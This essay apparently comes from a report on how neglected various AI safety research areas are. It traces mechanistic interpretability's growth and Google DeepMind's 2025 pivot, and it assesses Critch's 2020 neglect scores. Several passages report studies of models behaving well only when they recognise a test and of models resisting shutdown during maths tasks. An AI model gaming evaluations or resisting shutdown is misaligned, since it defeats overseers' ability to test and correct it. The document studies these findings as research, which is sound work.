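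The view that research on human oversight needs more people has persisted. The Alignment Project's list of underrated areas devotes a large share of its alignment questions to scalable oversight and debate, in which AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge, partly because the project's own researchers work on them. The government-backed fund is therefore close to Christiano's position in 2017, with more than a hundred times his budget.

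Companies might still work on this area for commercial reasons. They now sell AI agents that do long tasks, and a customer who cannot check the results has reason to pay for tools that can. The incentive is strongest for faults that show up later, such as a bug that crashes a program, and weakest for faults that neither the customer nor the company ever notices, which are the ones informed oversight was meant to cover.

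## Mechanistic interpretability, called neglected around 2019

When Christiano put "scalable transparency" on his list in 2017, Chris Olah was already studying the insides of neural networks at Google, and he later led a small team at OpenAI. The approach he named, mechanistic interpretability, had a handful of researchers around 2020 and perhaps two hundred by 2025. Olah was right that hardly anyone was doing his kind of work. Researchers still disagree about whether academics were already doing something very similar, and about whether too many newcomers then followed him into the field.

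### From a feature to a tested circuit

A neural network computes its answers using billions of numbers called parameters, which training adjusts automatically. When it processes a prompt, each layer turns one list of numbers into another, and these intermediate lists are called activations. Anyone with the model's files can read every parameter and activation, but the numbers aren't labeled with what they represent.

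In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of asking a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The answer "Austin" doesn't show whether the model worked out that Dallas is in Texas or memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

Researchers start by looking for *features*, patterns in the activations that correspond to something people recognise, such as Texas. They usually treat a feature as a direction. They multiply each activation by a fixed weight and add up the results, and the total is large when the text involves Texas and small otherwise. Single neurons rarely work as features because most respond to many unrelated words. This happens because a model stores more concepts than it has neurons, which researchers call *superposition*. With two neurons, for example, a model can store three concepts as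 directions 120 degrees apart. When one concept is active at full strength, measuring either of the others gives −0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees, instead of 0. These errors do little harm if the concepts seldom occur together, but the overlap makes it hard to tell what any one neuron is for.

To separate the concepts, researchers train a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to rebuild the activations from a very large set of directions while using only a few at a time. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet this way.

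The next step is to find out how features influence one another. A *circuit* is a group of connected features that do part of a task. In Amodei's example, the "Dallas" feature switches on "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together switch on "Austin".

The circuit is still a hypothesis, since "Texas" might be active without affecting the answer. To test it, a researcher can change that one feature and leave the rest of the computation alone. Let d_T and d_C be the directions for Texas and California, and let t be the strength of "Texas" while the model processes the Dallas question. The researcher asks the same question about San Francisco and records c, the strength of "California". They then rerun the Dallas question and, partway through, replace the activations a with a − t·d_T + c·d_C. If the circuit is real, the model should now answer "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentions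 Dallas. If it still answers "Austin", either the model computes the answer another way or the researcher has the wrong direction for Texas.

A coarser version of the test, *activation patching*, swaps whole chunks of activity. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gave an example in a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours. A researcher asks a model which sport Babe Ruth played, but replaces the activations in one part of the network with those from the same question about Michael Jordan. If the answer changes from baseball to basketball, that part contains the relevant knowledge.

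Even a successful intervention can mislead. Nanda cites a well-known experiment in which researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to get to the tower, the model gave train directions to Rome, which suggested that the edit had replaced a stored fact. Later work indicated that the edit had added a much stronger record without removing the old one. If a user mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the edited model answered "Rome".

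### What Olah said about the size of the area

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger (posting as evhub, 2019), is the fullest early account of Olah's case. Olah hoped that people would one day inspect a model before releasing it and start again if they found something dangerous. His team practised with an "auditing game", in which one researcher secretly altered a network, for example so that it labelled any picture with both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another researcher then had to find the change by examining the network's internals, without looking at its mistakes. Olah also hoped, more speculatively, for "microscope AI", in which people would train a model to predict some part of the world and then learn from what they found inside the model, without ever letting it act.

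Hubinger's post describes an opportunity that most researchers had little reason to take, though it gives no headcount and doesn't use the word "neglected". Olah thought many easy discoveries remained, and that people without much computing power could make them. But machine-learning departments hired and promoted people for papers that set new records on benchmarks, so it was hard to build a career on understanding existing models. Olah had founded a journal, *Distill*, partly to give such work academic standing. He also wanted to recruit neuroscientists and systems biologists, who he thought would have no trouble getting funding. On this account, the area was short of people, and money was not the main obstacle.

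Olah confirmed in the comments that the summary was accurate, though he credited many of the ideas to a wider group around *Distill*. Another commenter, Steven Byrnes, came closer to claiming that the neglect would last. Byrnes expected ordinary AI research to discover why some network designs work better than others, because that knowledge improves products. But understanding what a particular trained model had learned, Byrnes wrote, "won't necessarily happen automatically" unless people like Olah made it a priority. About a year later, Daniel Filan reviewed the post and wrote that the AI safety community underrated Olah's way of thinking. Filan thought the career incentives were still poor and hoped to know in about five years whether the attempt to redirect the field had worked.

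In August 2021 Olah, by then at Anthropic, said in 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* that not many people were thinking about the problem. He called his approach "a pretty niche thing", with a Slack group but no regular events. The interviewer, Wiblin, guessed that ten people worked on it, and Olah didn't correct him. Olah said that anyone who opened up a neural network and looked carefully would probably find something nobody had seen before. He could also imagine a thousand people auditing important models one day.

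Olah meant first of all that few people worked on circuits, which is absolute neglect. He also implied relative neglect. He said that if an alien organism that could translate languages and recognise images landed on Earth, biologists would fight each other to study it, but hardly anyone was trying to find out how neural networks did the same things. Unlike Andrew Critch, who scored interpretability among ten research areas in 2020, Olah gave no estimate of how neglected it was. He also didn't predict that it would stay small, and he was trying to make it grow.

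### From ten people to about two hundred

By 16 November 2022, when Conjecture published *Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research*, at least five organisations were working on mechanistic interpretability: Anthropic, Conjecture, DeepMind, OpenAI and Redwood Research. Conjecture, a London AI company, also reported a surge of independent researchers but could not say how many. The shallow reviews and McAleese's dataset later included counts of people.

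| Date | Estimate | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Around 2020 | a handful of people | Wiblin, looking back in 2025 |
| August 2021 | 10 people | Wiblin, in conversation with Olah |
| November 2022 | at least 5 organisations | Conjecture |
| 2023 | "80?" FTEs | shallow review |
| 2024 | 100+ FTEs | shallow review |
| July 2025 | a couple of hundred people | Nanda |
| September 2025 | 122 FTEs | McAleese, adding up one category |

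McAleese's figure has two large errors that partly offset each other: it includes all 40 of Anthropic's FTEs and leaves out Google DeepMind's interpretability team. Removing Anthropic would leave 82, which is certainly too low but still eight times Wiblin's guess for 2021. At the growth rates in McAleese's two datasets, 21% and 28% a year, technical AI safety as a whole would have grown by a factor of only 2.1 to 2.7 over those four years. Interpretability therefore grew faster than the field as a whole, even if twenty people were really working on it in 2021.

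Mechanistic interpretability's share of the field is harder to measure. McAleese's 122 FTEs are about 20% of the 2025 total. The share in 2020 depends on how many researchers the field had then. With 50, one of the lower estimates, ten people would already have been 20%, so the share would not have risen by 2025. Working back from McAleese's 300 for 2022 at 28% growth a year gives about 180 researchers in 2020, and ten people would have been 5 or 6% of them.

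Most of the increase in share seems to have come before the end of 2023. The rise from 80 to 100 or more in the following year is roughly consistent with the area growing as fast as the rest of the field. In 2022, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside rated transparency as not neglected, and the 2023 review said, with low confidence, that interpretability "probably has its share of people by now". Someone who chose the area because of Olah's 2021 interview had perhaps two years before that reason was out of date.

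### Why so many people came

The early researchers put a lot of effort into teaching. When Nanda appeared on Filan's AI alignment podcast, AXRP, in February 2023, he was doing independent research and writing materials to help build the field, and was about to join DeepMind. Conjecture had already recommended two of his reading guides to beginners. According to The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, he is also known for a YouTube channel that explains how neural networks work internally to a large audience. By 2025 he was taking on about eight new researchers every six months through MATS, an AI safety training programme.

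MATS began in 2021 and became one of the main ways into interpretability for people from outside machine learning, according to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the field by two academics. Nanda said the programme could take people from no experience to a conference paper within months. Redwood Research ran a separate course in machine-learning engineering. Charities linked to effective altruism gave millions of dollars in grants.

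Beginners could also do the research cheaply, as Olah had expected. A company trains a model once, and many people can then study it without paying for the training. Nanda thought interpretability needed unusually little computing power compared with frontier capabilities research. Some projects were expensive. His team's sparse autoencoders for a single family of Google models, Gemma 2, took 20 petabytes of storage and about as much computing power as training GPT-3, but other researchers could then use them at little cost.

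Companies also hired, and Conjecture attributed a substantial fraction of the growth to new teams at established organisations. Amodei wrote that he and Olah had made interpretability central to Anthropic from the start, and by 2025 the company was investing in interpretability start-ups. Nanda thought some start-ups in the area had a good chance of finding a product customers would pay for.

Some critics have suspected that companies fund interpretability because it helps them build more capable models. A commenter on *A rocket interpretability analogy* thought this explained only a small part of its popularity and put more weight on chance, such as which directions appeal to a laboratory's research leaders and whether good people are available and keen to do the work. Nanda similarly calls the area a "nerd snipe", meaning a puzzle that clever people find hard to resist. Olah said in 2019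 that he was probably driven more by the beauty of the results than by optimism about them. In *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews about how AI safety might prevent disaster, mechanistic interpretability was among the three research directions that excited people most.

### Were universities already doing it?

Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that much of the research was less new than its practitioners believed. Language-processing researchers had been publishing detailed studies of what neural networks learn about grammar and meaning since at least 2016. They held their first dedicated workshop, BlackboxNLP, in 2018, and it quickly became one of the most popular at their field's conferences. In 2020 the field's main conference added a track on interpretability. By 2021 a thriving community was studying the insides of language models.

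The newcomers seldom looked at earlier academic work. Until mid-2023 they mostly published on blogs and forums, and many academics didn't know they existed. When the two groups did meet, academics complained that alignment researchers kept reinventing old tools. In one case, Nanda's popular guide to the area traced activation patching to the Eiffel Tower experiment, published in 2022, but Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that two academic groups had applied the technique to neural networks in 2020.

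Olah described the benefit of understanding what goes on inside AI systems, but he counted only the people who studied circuits. *ITN 201* warns about this mismatch between a broad benefit and a narrow headcount.

In the 2021 interview, though, Olah praised the "significant community" studying language models and described himself as an amateur in that area, which he had just entered. He counted circuits separately because, as far as he knew, none of the existing work had produced a mechanistic explanation built up from the model's parts. Much of it started with a linguistic idea, such as the difference between a noun and a verb, and checked whether the activations contained it. Olah wanted to start from the network and find out what was there, including things nobody had thought to look for.

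The history partly supports this distinction. Saphra and Wiegreffe accept that his approach was new and important in computer vision, where most interpretability research highlighted the pixels that had influenced an answer. They also describe the discovery of *induction heads* in language models as an advance that excited academics. An induction head is a component that helps a model continue a repeated pattern. Given the letters ABABA, it finds an earlier A and predicts the letter that followed it, B. The discovery explained how pairs of such components worked together, whereas earlier studies had described them one at a time. But academics had been studying individual neurons in language models for years, and many had confirmed their findings by intervening on the network.

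One of the most practical tools mechanistic interpretability could offer, the probe, is older than the area itself, which is more awkward for the newcomers. A probe is a simple statistical test, often a linear formula, that checks whether a model's activations carry some piece of information. Academics were using probes by 2016. In 2025 Nanda, who by then had led one of the largest efforts on sparse autoencoders, called himself a convert to probes. His team had tested both methods on detecting harmful requests that users had disguised to get past a model's safeguards. The probes did better, with an accuracy of about 99.9%, and needed little enough computation to run every time someone used the model. Nanda warned 80,000 Hours against reading too much into the figure, because few people had yet tried to fool such a probe.

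Academics had also found problems with probes that the newcomers should have known about. Some early probes seemed to extract more information from random numbers than from a trained model, which meant the probe was learning the task on its own. Academics had developed controls for this before most alignment researchers started using probes.

Olah's judgment was therefore right about computer vision in 2019 and 2020, but only half right about language models, where few people were tracing circuits but many were asking closely related questions. The newcomers still changed the older field a great deal. Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute its new popularity to them, and many academics now call their own research mechanistic.

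### What the early entrants achieved, and whether too many followed

Some of the hopes in Hubinger's post have come partly true. Anthropic later ran a version of the auditing game with a language model. One team trained the model to pursue a hidden goal, and several others tried to discover it. Most of them succeeded, and the winning team used sparse autoencoders. The result shows that the tools can help, but the evidence comes from a few teams and a deliberately planted goal.

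Microscope AI has one known success. Filan had observed in his review that Go players learned a lot from watching strong programs play but, as far as he knew, nothing from looking inside them. Lisa Schut, Been Kim and colleagues later extracted strategic ideas from AlphaZero, a chess program, and taught them to grandmasters, including former world champions. Nanda knew of no other case of people learning superhuman knowledge from inside a model, and said this one had taken a great deal of effort.

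Researchers have made slower progress toward the larger goal of understanding whole networks. In 2021 the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood had 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions. Olah said this worried him most. He hoped that repeated patterns would shorten the work, as they had in one study where symmetry made a circuit 50 times simpler. Filan doubted that a method based on inspecting every neuron by hand would scale. Automation has since helped. By 2025 Anthropic had found 30 million features in a medium-sized model, but Amodei estimated that year that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. He also expected there to be millions of circuits, of which researchers had traced a small number by hand.

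By then some people in the area thought it had attracted too many researchers. Nanda told Wiblin that, for anyone trying to allocate people efficiently, interpretability was probably "disproportionately oversubscribed", because it was so appealing and had better teaching materials than newer areas. He thought someone with no preference should probably work on something else, and named AI control and scalable oversight as subjects that got less attention. He also said that some researchers were still reverse-engineering small networks trained on toy problems, work that had been popular three years earlier but no longer taught anyone very much.

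Under the logarithmic rule, one more person adds about a twentieth as much to an area of 200 people as to an area of ten. But Nanda, who could see the crowding better than most, wasn't sure that entering the area had become much less valuable than a few years before. Newcomers now had a clearer list of useful things to do, whereas the first researchers had spent years on dead ends. Olah described his own first three years or so similarly. The rule leaves this out because it assumes researchers can tell from the start which problems are easy.

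Nanda also objected that when people in AI safety use the idea of neglect, they assume researchers can switch areas without losing much. He thought he would be far less effective outside interpretability, because he needs quick results to stay motivated and finds its problems beautiful. He also wanted more talented people in every part of AI safety, including his own. His position is consistent, since interpretability can have too few people for its importance and still have more than its share of the people available.

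The crowding may have been worst around sparse autoencoders. Anthropic published promising results with them in 2023, and other groups soon published many follow-up papers. Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on the same technique. A field of 200 people is effectively more crowded when half of them are improving the same tool than when they are trying many different things.

### Google DeepMind changes course

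In early December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up on completely reverse-engineering neural networks. The team was disappointed with the results of this more ambitious research, both its own and other people's. It would instead choose problems that matter for the safety of very capable AI and measure its progress on tasks with a clear result.

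Sparse autoencoders were its main example. Researchers had judged them largely by how closely the autoencoders reconstructed a model's activations. The reconstructions improved but never became perfect, and nobody knew how much error was acceptable. Google DeepMind learned more by testing predictions. If autoencoders isolated clean concepts, a detector built on them should handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but it mostly didn't. The team still found autoencoders useful for discovering things it had not thought to look for, but not useful enough to justify the amount of work the field was putting into them.

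The announcement contrasts this with a project at Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour, and the rate unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it noticed one. Researchers gave the model two contrasting prompts and used the difference between the resulting activations as a direction for "this is a test". Subtracting that direction as the model ran raised the rate to about 8%. This method, called steering, needed only one pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

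The episode is also some of the best evidence that Olah was right about relative neglect. One of Anthropic's safety tests had stopped working, and people who knew how to manipulate a model's internals could partly repair it. If nobody had developed those skills, Anthropic might have trusted the test's 0% result. But the repair needed very little of the detailed understanding that most of the field had been pursuing.

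Sometimes researchers can explain a model's behaviour without examining its internals. After another group reported that models would resist being shut down in the middle of a set of maths problems, Nanda's colleague Senthooran Rajamanoharan read the models' written reasoning. It seemed confused about whether the user wanted the task finished or the shutdown allowed. The resistance disappeared when the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority.

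Google DeepMind now applies the word "neglected" to safety problems outside traditional interpretability where the same skills are useful. Its examples include stopping models from behaving differently when they are being tested, building monitors from probes that take little compute, and finding out why a model did something alarming. The team argues mainly from comparative advantage. It says people who have spent years working with activations can do some of this work better than other safety researchers, so they should do it even if the results no longer look like interpretability. The team wants some ambitious reverse-engineering to continue as one bet among several, but thinks the next interpretability researcher will probably do more good on practical problems.

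Nanda's own hopes had fallen before the announcement. He once thought there was a low chance that interpretability would be "an incredibly big deal", but by July 2025 he saw a high chance that it would be "a medium big deal". He no longer expected anyone to understand a model well enough to guarantee that it wasn't deceiving people, because the deception could be in whatever part remained unexplained. But he didn't expect any other method to provide that guarantee either, and said his change of mind was no reason to cut investment heavily. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on the new strategy, Nanda (2025) again used the Sonnet case to argue for simple methods and practical tests.

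### Amodei's opposite advice

A few months before Nanda's interview, Amodei had asked for much more of the ambitious kind of work. He wanted something like a brain scan for AI that would reveal most of a model's dangerous tendencies. He bet strongly that it would exist within five to ten years, but he worried that AI might become extremely powerful as early as 2026 or 2027. He urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to spend more on interpretability and wrote that the area needed many more academics and independent researchers. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

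This judgment is about relative neglect, and it was made when the area already had well over a hundred people. Amodei compares the size of the effort with the danger of running very powerful systems that nobody understands, and by that standard a couple of hundred people is a tiny number. Nanda mostly agrees, but they differ over what additional researchers could achieve. If more people would bring a reliable scan years closer, Amodei is right to ask for them, even if the area looks crowded compared with the rest of AI safety. If extra effort wouldn't overcome the remaining obstacles, most of those people would do more good working on simpler tools or in other areas.

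Google DeepMind lists several obstacles to such a scan. Features spread across several layers, and networks can compensate when a researcher disables one of their parts, which spoils the experiment. Newer models also work through long chains of written reasoning and use outside tools, so there is far more to explain than a single pass through the network. Still, the team says it can't rule out success with more time and investment. Amodei also has a commercial interest in the question. Anthropic sells AI models, was recruiting interpretability researchers and hoped to gain an advantage over competitors by explaining its models' decisions to customers. Nanda's team, by contrast, was explaining why it had abandoned its own earlier strategy, which people rarely do to make themselves look good.

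As of December 2026, it is too early to say whether Anthropic will meet its target for 2027. There is also no headcount for 2026, so it is unclear whether researchers followed Google DeepMind out of ambitious interpretability during the year. A future count may miss such a change, since a person who moves from circuits to probes or audits can keep the same job title. Saphra and Wiegreffe already thought in 2024 that alignment researchers might one day turn away from mechanistic interpretability and take some of its funding with them, but that others would continue the research.

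## Andrew Critch's scores of 2020 for ten research areas

Olah described only his own area, but in November 2020 Andrew Critch, a research scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, assessed ten, including some he thought hardly worth entering. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) gave each area a neglect score out of ten for 2015 and for 2020, and forecast its score for 2030. The list is complete and dated, so his misses stay on record, but only the 2030 scores are forecasts, since he assigned the 2015 scores in hindsight.

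Earlier that year, Critch and David Krueger had written a long report on how 29 directions in AI research relate to existential risk (risk on the scale of human extinction). CHAI announced it in *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish “AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)”* (2020). The November post was for students and researchers considering a change of field. Critch called the scores entirely subjective and said he had not deferred to anyone else's judgment. He also scored how much each area would help to prevent an existential catastrophe, and most of the later argument was about those scores.

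| Area | What researchers study | Neglect, 2015 | Neglect, 2020 | Neglect, 2030 (forecast) | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to changed conditions | How to keep a system reliable when its surroundings differ from its training | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent foundations | What agents, goals and decisions are | 9 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | How several AIs learn by trial and error alongside one another | 5 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
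| Preference learning | How an AI can learn what people want | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Side-effect minimisation | How to stop an AI doing damage on the way to its goal | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | How people and machines, usually robots, act together | 5 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Interpretability | How to make an AI's reasoning understandable | 8 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Fairness | How to stop an AI treating people unfairly | 7 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
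| Computational social choice | How algorithms can turn many people's wishes into one decision | 7 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Accountability | How to hold people and institutions responsible for what AI does | 8 | 7 | 5 | 8 |

### What a neglect score means

Critch used "neglect" in a relative sense, comparing the technical progress researchers had made in an area with how much he thought it needed. He added that he wasn't measuring "buzz", though buzz can bring people in and so predict later progress.

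He gave the scale no unit, which makes the scores hard to check. Suppose, for illustration, that the score is 10 × (1 − progress ÷ need). Accountability's 7 in 2020 would mean that researchers had made 30% of the progress needed, and the 5 forecast for 2030 would mean 50%. If more powerful AI doubled the need by 2030, total progress would have to more than triple for the score to reach 5. If progress only doubled, the score would stay at 7. Counting people or papers gives some idea of progress but doesn't help estimate the need.

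Critch had a related problem with human-robot interaction, which he found uniquely difficult to score. It was already an established field, but he wanted most AI researchers to move into it, because the work would force them to think about real people and their vulnerabilities. He thought there was more than a 1% chance of such a shift if another 100 researchers made it their goal. The area was far too small compared with what he hoped for, so he put 5, 4 and 3 in the table. He gave alternative scores of 4, 3 and 2 for readers who wanted a small field that they could shape by entering early.

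He did this for only one area. Elsewhere he did not separate the two meanings. For example, he called accountability both highly neglected relative to where he wanted it and very small. A student who wants an uncrowded field therefore can't tell how far to adjust the scores in the other nine rows.

### Who would pay for the work

Critch relied mainly on commercial demand to predict which areas would stop being neglected. Companies need robust systems before they can release products, so he thought robustness was never likely to be neglected for long. Advertisers had always needed to know what people prefer, so if a new way of training AI replaced reinforcement learning, he expected preference learning for that method to follow soon. Interpretability was still fairly neglected in 2020, but he thought companies would find that they could develop products faster if they understood their own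 systems.

He expected multi-agent reinforcement learning to grow for a more technical reason. When AIs train against one another, each one's improvement makes the task harder for the rest, so researchers get increasingly difficult exercises without having to design them.

Demand is weaker when the people who would benefit are neither the company nor its customers. Critch's clearest case is side effects. Suppose two companies each run a purchasing agent, and the agents bid against each other until a hospital that deals with neither company can't afford supplies. Both customers got what they asked for, and a court would struggle to say who was responsible. Critch thought legal systems handle such harms badly because they look for one responsible party. He therefore expected the neglect of side effects to fall by only a point in ten years.

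Accountability has a similar problem, because a company has little reason to pay for research that makes the company easier to blame. Critch compared software with pharmaceuticals, where a company that wants to make synthetic viruses needs certification, has to follow standard safety protocols and must accept outside audits. In 2020, by contrast, a company could develop almost any algorithm in private.

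His other reason to expect growth was political pressure, which he called "governance demand". His examples were the demands that AI be fair and that it not cause human extinction. Legislators seldom require what looks impossible, and companies can more easily dismiss a demand as unrealistic when the necessary technique is ten years away than when it is one year away. Critch thought researchers could do most for existential safety by anticipating such demands and showing that companies could meet them. He expected social choice to become more popular as technology companies came under pressure to make decisions on behalf of whole societies.

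Neither customers nor political pressure drove work on agent foundations. Critch estimated that about half of the world's progress in the area came from MIRI, which had a small staff, and he saw little growth in universities. He did not expect that to change by default, though he hoped posts like his might help.

Every score in the table falls from 2015 to 2020 and again from 2020 to 2030. The average goes from 6.5 to 4.6 to 2.8. Since AI safety was growing, it was easy to predict that most areas would become less neglected. The order of the areas is a better test of Critch's judgment.

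### The forecasts that can be checked

Four years remain before 2030, but the forecasts at the two extremes already look accurate. Preference learning, whose neglect score was forecast to reach 0, became the basis of human feedback for language models, which employed around a thousand people by 2023. Critch was right that it would be applied to whatever kind of AI came next. Agent foundations, forecast to remain the most neglected of the ten areas, is still tiny. He was probably wrong that its neglect would ease slightly, because MIRI, which he thought was producing half the progress, later gave up the work and nobody replaced it.

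He also expected the neglect of interpretability to fall sharply, from 6 to 2. The number of people in mechanistic interpretability rose from about ten to about two hundred, but his category was broader, and his examples suggest he had a different kind of research in mind. Of the seven interpretability papers he recommended, four have Cynthia Rudin as an author and one has Olah. Rudin argues for models that people can understand without further explanation. Most of the newcomers have instead analyzed the internals of large networks that nobody designed to be readable.

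For a view of the broader area, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI) uses keywords to count papers on "responsible AI" at six conferences. The 2020 figures come from its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) and the 2025 figures from its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A paper can count under more than one topic.

| Topic | Papers, 2020 | Papers, 2025 | Growth |
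|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness and bias | 98 | 462 | 4.7-fold |
| Security and safety | 168 | 641 | 3.8-fold |
| Transparency and explainability | 134 | 405 | 3.0-fold |
| Privacy and data governance | 124 | 248 | 2.0-fold |
| All responsible-AI papers | 489 | 1,521 | 3.1-fold |

Papers on transparency and explainability grew no faster than responsible AI as a whole, so interpretability outpaced the field only in the part where Olah's followers worked. Commercial demand was also only one of the reasons people joined. If a score of 2 means that researchers have made most of the progress needed, Amodei's 2025 call for much more interpretability research suggests that the forecast was too optimistic.

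Fairness grew fastest of the four topics, with growth 1.5 times that of the whole. That fits the forecast of a small further fall, from 3 to 2, but the difference is too small to show clearly that the area gained share. Responsible AI has stayed at around 8% of papers at the general conferences since 2019, according to Stanford HAI, so most of the increase reflects the growth of AI research in general.

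Commercial demand alone would not have predicted the growth of fairness research. In a 2025 survey of business leaders by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey, only 30% considered equity and fairness a relevant risk, down from 34% a year earlier, while 74% considered inaccuracy one. If companies' concerns decided what researchers study, fairness should have been among the slowest topics to grow. Critch had attributed its growth to excitement about the topic and political demand, which was the better guess. He also warned that hardly any of the work was aimed at catastrophic risks, so the field could attract many researchers and still produce very little of the work he wanted.

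The same survey supports his reasoning about robustness, since 71% of the organisations said they were actively working to reduce inaccuracy. However, nobody publishes a separate count of robustness research. The results are also mixed. On one test of common sense in Slovenian, several leading models lost close to half their accuracy when the questions were in a regional dialect. Robustness no longer lacks attention, but a score of 1 is hard to defend because it implies that the problem is nearly under control.

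Accountability is harder still to assess, because Stanford HAI lists it as part of responsible AI but doesn't count papers on it. The limited evidence suggests that the need is still far from met, as Critch expected. AI companies' average score on an index of how much they disclose about their models rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that there is little stable scientific consensus and that safety practices often conflict with established ways of managing risk. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) were still asking for attention to shift to accountability, partly as an alternative to debates about superintelligence. Critch, by contrast, valued accountability because he was worried about extinction.

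### Areas that changed under the same name

The other four forecasts can't be scored fairly because the research changed too much. In 2020 multi-agent work mostly meant training small AIs together in games and simulations, such as robot football. Now it also covers language-model agents that act for different people and interact in ordinary use. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) includes "multi-agent stability" among its principles for managing the risks of AI agents. It also lists traceable identity and auditability, which belong under accountability in Critch's table.

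A score of 0 might suit the old training methods, but it would be absurd for the safety of many agents acting together. Critch had separated the two. He thought most multi-agent research would help companies deploy fleets of fast-moving machines, and that the useful part was cooperation between agents trained by different organisations. He did not expect the field to become more civic-minded. Very little research on the useful part existed at the time. Sammy Martin, a commenter who was working on it, knew of a new OpenAI paper and a small amount of earlier work on learning agents in social dilemmas, plus two papers on simple learning algorithms in repeated votes.

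In the month Critch published his scores, Martin also asked whether research that uses voting rules to make learning agents cooperate was multi-agent learning or social choice. The classification affected the research's score, because Critch had given multi-agent learning 2 for helpfulness and social choice 7.

Social choice has since become harder to separate from alignment. Its basic difficulty is that a group may have no consistent preference. Suppose three people rank three rules for a chatbot. One prefers A to B to C, another B to C to A, and the last C to A to B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so whichever rule the developer picks, a majority would rather have another. Researchers who work on this problem for language models now often call it pluralistic alignment, which means aligning AI with people who disagree. In the most recent annual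 survey of alignment agendas, the two entries closest to social choice list 17 papers and posts between them, while two entries on reverse-engineering neural networks list 77. One of the first two entries concerns aligning AI to a "social contract", close to the "algorithmic social contract" that Critch wanted researchers to develop. These counts suggest that the area is still small within alignment, but they leave out the older academic field, which was most of what he was scoring.

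The term "side-effect minimisation" is now rarely used. Researchers around 2020 usually subtracted a penalty from the agent's reward. If a robot earns 10 points for carrying a box straight through a vase and 9 for going around it, a penalty of 3 for irreversible damage makes the detour the better choice, by 9 to 7. It was hard to define damage without listing every object that people care about. The same annual survey no longer has an entry for side effects, though it has small ones on related subjects, such as getting an AI to stop at a good enough result. Developers can also limit the damage an agent does by restricting what it can access, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute puts "least privilege" first among its principles for agents. Work on the original technique has therefore shrunk, although work on all ways of limiting harm from agents, taken together, has grown.

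Critch said that human-robot interaction usually involved physical robots "but not always". If chatbots count, much of the AI industry now works on interaction between people and machines; otherwise, AI researchers never made the move he hoped for. A small alignment research agenda on assistance continues some of the theory he recommended, in which a robot helps a person while still unsure what the person wants.

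### What other researchers disputed

Readers left 34 comments on the post, but almost none questioned the neglect scores. Criticism at that point might have improved the forecasts. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, summarised only the helpfulness column because he thought people disagreed most about that.

Christiano began with robustness, which Critch had given 1 for helpfulness because he expected companies to use any progress to release products sooner. Christiano thought companies weigh several qualities together. Suppose a company releases a system when its scores for reliability and speed add up to 12. If research makes reliability easier to achieve, the company might release a system with 8 for reliability and 4 for speed instead of one with 6 for each, and the public would get a safer product. Critch replied that reliability dominates these decisions so strongly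 that he treats it as the only factor. On that view, the company releases the system when reliability reaches 6, and research only makes that happen sooner.

They disagreed more deeply about what to do once each AI serves its user well. Christiano expected firms, governments and markets to put such systems to work, much as they now employ people. He agreed that institutions would need to improve, but thought computer scientists were not the best people to improve them and that the work would mostly not look like research on social choice. Critch answered that "turning up the volume" on everyone's individual power could make society less stable. He wanted systems that obeyed their users and that other people could also see were fair and beneficial. He attributed more of his estimate of existential risk to failures of this kind than to any other single source.

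Martin defended Critch by asking why anyone would put all their hopes on aligning single systems when the alternative was relatively neglected. Christiano said he was trying to understand why the alternative would be more important "even before considering neglectedness". This is a fair reply, since a low headcount is not evidence of whether an area matters.

A commenter called Nisan raised a more serious problem with using commercial demand as a guide. A company needs its product to pass an internal review and not provoke immediate lawsuits, but Nisan doubted that a system that met this standard would be aligned well enough to avoid catastrophe. If Nisan was right, companies can assign many people to an area and still neglect the part that safety depends on. This has happened with human feedback, where far more people tune models than study how to oversee them.

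Shah thought the supposedly unhelpful areas were necessary for meeting the political demands that Critch wanted to meet. For example, if a government required that chatbots never lead people to believe they are human, developers would have to use methods close to preference learning to teach a model which replies break the rule. They would then have to make sure the model obeys the rule in unfamiliar conversations, which is a robustness problem.

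Filan worried that Critch was too trusting of political demands in general. Established companies can capture their regulators, who are then lenient with them and strict with newcomers. Critch agreed that researchers should help only with legitimate demands. He valued the European Union's data-protection law mainly because it had started a process for the public to decide what companies may do with data.

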